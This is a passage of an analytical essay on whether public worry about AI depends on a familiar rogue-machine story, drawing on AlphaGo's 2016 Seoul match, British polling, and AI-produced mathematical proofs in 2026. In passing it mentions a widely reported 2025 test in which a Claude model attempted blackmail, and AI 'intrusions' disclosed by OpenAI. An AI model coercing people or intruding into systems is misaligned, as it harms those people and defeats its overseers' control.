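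Britain provides a clearer case of heavy coverage with little effect. In the autumn of 2023, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the newspapers were full of warnings about human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life. Both figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked. The question measures what comes to mind rather than how worried people are, but it should have shown a change if months of warnings had made the rogue-machine story more prominent in people's minds. Britons seem to have become more worried since, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026 after a week of warnings, when a burst of concern would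 be at its height.

It is too early to say which kind of change the intrusions caused, if any. Later polls will also reflect the autumn's other AI news, including its mathematical results. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could still help. The centre questioned Americans about AI in February and March, and again in a round that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the centre repeats the questions, it will have two readings from before the intrusions and one from well after them, which is more than exists for any earlier event that resembled the story.

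## Large advances that did not resemble the story

The intrusions of 2026 help show whether resemblance to the rogue-machine story is enough to raise concern. To test whether that resemblance is necessary, we need to look at large advances that had very little of it. It is fairer to choose advances that surprised specialists, because choosing ones the public ignored would favor the conclusion that people need a story before they worry.

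In 2015 many researchers thought computers were about ten years from beating a top player at the board game Go, but a program did it the following March. Mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their field, to remain unsolved for much longer. As Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, but it came in November 2026.

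### AlphaGo in Seoul

DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, it won all but the fourth. AlphaGo could not speak, and a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board. By the rough scoring used for other systems, AlphaGo scores one and a half out of five for resemblance to the rogue-machine story, the same as Deep Blue.

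Many South Koreans were dismayed all the same. South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* quotes a local headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go reporter who said the evening was gloomy and many people drank alcohol. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes an account of widespread concern about what AI could do. This reaction is probably the best counterexample to the claim that people worry about an advance only if it looks like HAL.

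The government responded within days. On 17 March President Park Geun-hye called AI a possible "blessing for human society" and said Koreans were "ironically lucky" to have learned its importance before it was too late. She promised the industry about $860 million by 2020. The science ministry also published a strategy for strengthening the AI industry, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*. The government probably would not have funded AI this way if it had thought voters were afraid of a machine uprising. Newspapers worried that the country was falling behind in an important industry.

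Some of the talk of a takeover came from abroad. The American site Gizmodo ran an article about Park's investment plan under the headline *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. An earlier Gizmodo article relayed a *New Scientist* report of fears in South Korea about the future of AI but also included a joke about the Terminator, so it is hard to tell which fears were Korean and which were the writer's.

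English-language accounts of the episode rely on headlines and interviews, and none seems to cite a survey in which Koreans were asked the same question before and after the match. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) discusses the match alongside a survey released at about the same time, in which 60% of people feared that AI would take jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. But the British Science Association commissioned that survey, and it can't show what Koreans thought or whether AlphaGo changed anyone's mind.

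Later surveys suggest that the shock did not leave a lasting fear of machines. When Kelley and colleagues asked people in eight countries about AI in 2019, South Koreans were the most likely to call it useful (19%) and the least likely to call it exciting (6%). Relatively few South Koreans gave worried answers, and many mentioned assistants and home automation. Worry about jobs may have lasted longer, since *Public Perception of AI* (2024) places South Koreans among the nationalities most worried about AI replacing them at work.

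### A story about a contest

A defender of the many-stories view could say that AlphaGo fit a familiar story other than the one about a rogue machine. In the ballad of John Henry, the best human worker challenges a machine in public and dies. Apart from the death, the same plot fits Lee's defeat, which came after he had predicted that he would win easily.

AlphaGo's victory also fit a familiar story about a country losing ground to a rival. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* describes Go as a source of cultural pride and the defeat as a humiliation. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik convinced many Americans that a rival was overtaking them, and their government responded by spending heavily on science. Park's speech and the headlines about falling behind follow that pattern closely. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers*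 (2018).

Korea Exposé also remarks that AI had previously seemed like a faceless personality from the film *Her*, and that the match made it personal. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the list of five parts. AlphaGo didn't talk, but it seemed closer than the constantly talking AI in *Her* because it had beaten someone Koreans knew. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *The AlphaGo shock* attributes the public's interest to AlphaGo's ability to play as humans do. Perhaps people can sense a personality in a style of play, but adding a point for that now would mean adjusting the score after seeing the result.

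Live television is a different kind of explanation because it is a way of telling a story rather than a story. Korean channels broadcast the games live. The five games were spread over a week, so viewers had time to hope, especially after Lee won the fourth, and journalists had a new result to report every day or two. A sceptic would call this a simple effect of heavy coverage.

 

Two other versions of AlphaGo help show how much the contest mattered. An earlier version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in a private match in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. South Koreans took that news calmly, and many still expected Lee to win. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It was arguably the larger technical advance, but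 it caused no comparable shock.

So the alarm did not follow the size of the advance. We can't tell from these comparisons which feature of the Seoul match caused the alarm, because neither Fan Hui's defeat nor AlphaGo Zero involved a Korean champion or a live national audience. AlphaGo Zero also came after the Seoul match, when superhuman Go was no longer news.

Stories about contests between humans and machines were widely known long before 2016, but the only hint that people thought of one unprompted is the title of *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study of how people perceived AI during that year's match.

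The phrase "AlphaGo shock" may also exaggerate how anxious ordinary people were. *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) treats it as a buzzword and examines the rhetoric of those who used it. An economist quoted by the NZ Herald said investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match. Officials who wanted money for AI had a reason to keep talking about the shock.

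AlphaGo is therefore strong evidence against the claim that broad anxiety about AI requires the rogue-machine story. It is much weaker evidence about concern over an AI takeover, which nobody seems to have measured in South Korea at the time.

### The mathematics of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 had no human opponent and no live audience. The table lists five of the largest.

| Result | Who released it | What it established |
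|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September | The equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI, October | For many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November | The number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a known estimate |
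| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI, November | No short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity derived from a grid of numbers |
| Matrix multiplication | OpenAI, November | Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, and no method needs fewer |

The October result came out alongside hundreds of others, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history in *The Mathocalypse*.

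These advances have little in common with the rogue-machine story, since a proof has no goals and can't control anything. But Claude can talk, and a Claude model had attempted blackmail in the widely reported 2025 test. If speech and a bad reputation were enough to remind people of HAL, the Riemann proof should have done so more readily than AlphaFold did.

General news outlets mostly presented the proof as a solved riddle. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) is typical. None of nine headlines about the proof from general outlets described a machine as escaping, rebelling or going rogue, whereas seven of ten headlines about OpenAI's intrusion did. Both samples are small and unsystematic. A trace of the rogue-machine story did appear in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), which mentioned people who wondered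 whether superintelligence was beginning.

Writers who saw a danger usually saw one that differed from the familiar story. Munchau (2026), in *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*, took the proof as a warning about jobs. A *Guardian* editorial, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AI协助证明黎曼猜想后，《卫报》警告更大的危险可能尚未公开* (2026), warned of secret code-breaking and of economic power passing to a few billionaires. It argued that AI could concentrate power this way without becoming conscious or escaping control. It also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

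The most vivid public fear was about bank accounts. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes social media users who panicked that AI would next solve P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving such problems could break the encryption that protects banking and private messages. One user wrote that bitcoin would be worthless if P equals NP.

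The Riemann proof did not itself endanger any of this. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so a code-breaker could already have relied on it. People were reacting to what the proof implied about AI's ability. *Sneakers* (1992), a film about a device that breaks every code, is a possible source of the fear, but none of the people Raw Story quotes mentioned it. Their fear seems to have required only the idea that hard mathematics protects their money. The article quotes only a handful of posts, which is poor evidence of a panic and doesn't show how common the fear was.

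No pollster seems to have asked people whether the proofs worried them. On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, YouGov published a question, *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), about whether AI would surpass the best human mathematicians. People who welcomed that prospect and people who dreaded it could both answer yes. General measures of concern had hardly moved by October, after the Navier–Stokes result, but they can't isolate the effect of one piece of news.

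### What the experts were afraid of

Specialists reacted much more strongly. In May, after an OpenAI model solved a well-known problem in geometry, Aaronson (2026) titled a post *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. When the matrix multiplication result appeared in November, he chose the title *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. He wrote that he had never expected proving any such limit to be much easier than proving that P does not equal NP. To feel that shock, a reader has to know how hard the problem was, which they could not have learned from a film.

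The experts' alarm was mostly about their profession, so it gives only limited support to the idea that understanding an advance can make people worry about losing control of AI without a familiar story. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, feared for their jobs. Saunders's *AI has solved a host of big maths problems* (2026) described an identity crisis. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss research in the age of AI. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026), their five working groups covered publishing and evaluating research, coordinated action, open-source tools, computer-checked proofs, and collaboration with AI companies, and none was devoted to keeping AI under control.

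Others worried about losing the point of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, which millions of lines of computer code do not. Alpöge himself, quoted in Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), called the result the loss of "a principal guiding light", though he also saw it as the dawn of something greater. Some experts were fairly calm. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicted that people would eventually understand the October proofs and write readable versions, and joked about his own failed forecasts.

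This response seems to come more from what mathematicians had to lose than from their understanding of the results. They had more to lose than anyone else, but they also had a familiar story available, one close to the ballad of John Henry. Aaronson's nine-year-old son taunted his mother, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, by saying that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. To separate the effects of stakes and understanding, researchers could compare retired mathematicians, who understand the results but have no job to lose, with first-year students, who may lose a career but can't yet follow the proofs.

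The people who connected the Riemann proof with losing control of AI already had a story about it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined someone asking an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI turning the solar system into computing equipment to do so. Unlike HAL, Bostrom's machine never rebels; it carries out its task without limit. Kai Williams recalls this scenario and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a company announcing that it had a huge stock of enriched uranium. Few people outside AI safety know the scenario. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for two decades, so the proof can't have caused his alarm.

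A smaller case is the best example of technical understanding, rather than a familiar story, alerting someone to a possible danger. In October, according to Raw Story, AI models from OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which makes a stronger claim than P ≠ NP about how long certain problems take to solve. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said one of his first questions to OpenAI was whether the result left any encryption insecure. The company checked and was reasonably confident that it did not. Williams saw the possible danger because he knew what encryption depends on, but his worry was specific and an answer could settle it, unlike a general fear of machines.

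There may also be good reasons not to find a proof frightening. Kai Williams points out that the ability to solve such problems might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Someone who wasn't worried by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have sensibly guessed that the ability was limited in this way.

### Storms and mammograms

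Two useful systems provide a contrast, though they are less technically surprising than the proofs. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase.

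Neither system speaks or has goals beyond its task, and neither seems to have caused broad alarm. Public approval is a plausible reason, since most Americans want AI to play some part in weather forecasting and people in Britain like the idea of using AI to detect cancer. A forecaster or radiologist also remains responsible for the decision. But those surveys asked about general uses of AI. Most respondents had probably never heard of these particular systems, and those who approve of AI cancer detection may have no opinion about the Swedish trial.

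### What silence can show

When an advance causes no visible concern, people may approve of it, may not know about it, or may know about it but have no story that makes it seem dangerous. Only the last explanation supports the ready-story view. Nobody asked people about the mathematical results, so we can't be sure they were unconcerned.

A survey could separate these explanations fairly cheaply:

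1. Ask whether people have heard of several recent advances, including an invented one, to identify those who say yes to everything.
2. Ask those who have heard of an advance to describe what it did.
3. Ask whether it is good, bad or neither, and how worried it makes them.
4. Ask what, if anything, could go wrong because of it, and let them answer in their own words.
5. Give some people, chosen at random, a plain account of the advance and its possible dangers. Give others the same facts as a short plot with characters, and a third group nothing. Then ask everyone again how worried they are.

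| Reason for low concern | Heard of the advance | First opinion | After the plain account | After the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Mostly yes | Good | Worry stays low | Worry stays low |
| Ignorance | Mostly no | None | Worry rises | Worry rises about as much |
| No story | Mostly yes | Neither good nor bad | Worry stays low | Worry rises |

The plain account has to mention the same dangers as the plot. Otherwise a rise in worry after the plot might only mean that people had learned of a danger. Answers to the fourth question would also show which stories people think of without help. If many of those who had heard of the Riemann proof wrote about stolen savings or lost jobs, and few wrote about machines taking over, that would support the many-stories view much better than headlines can.
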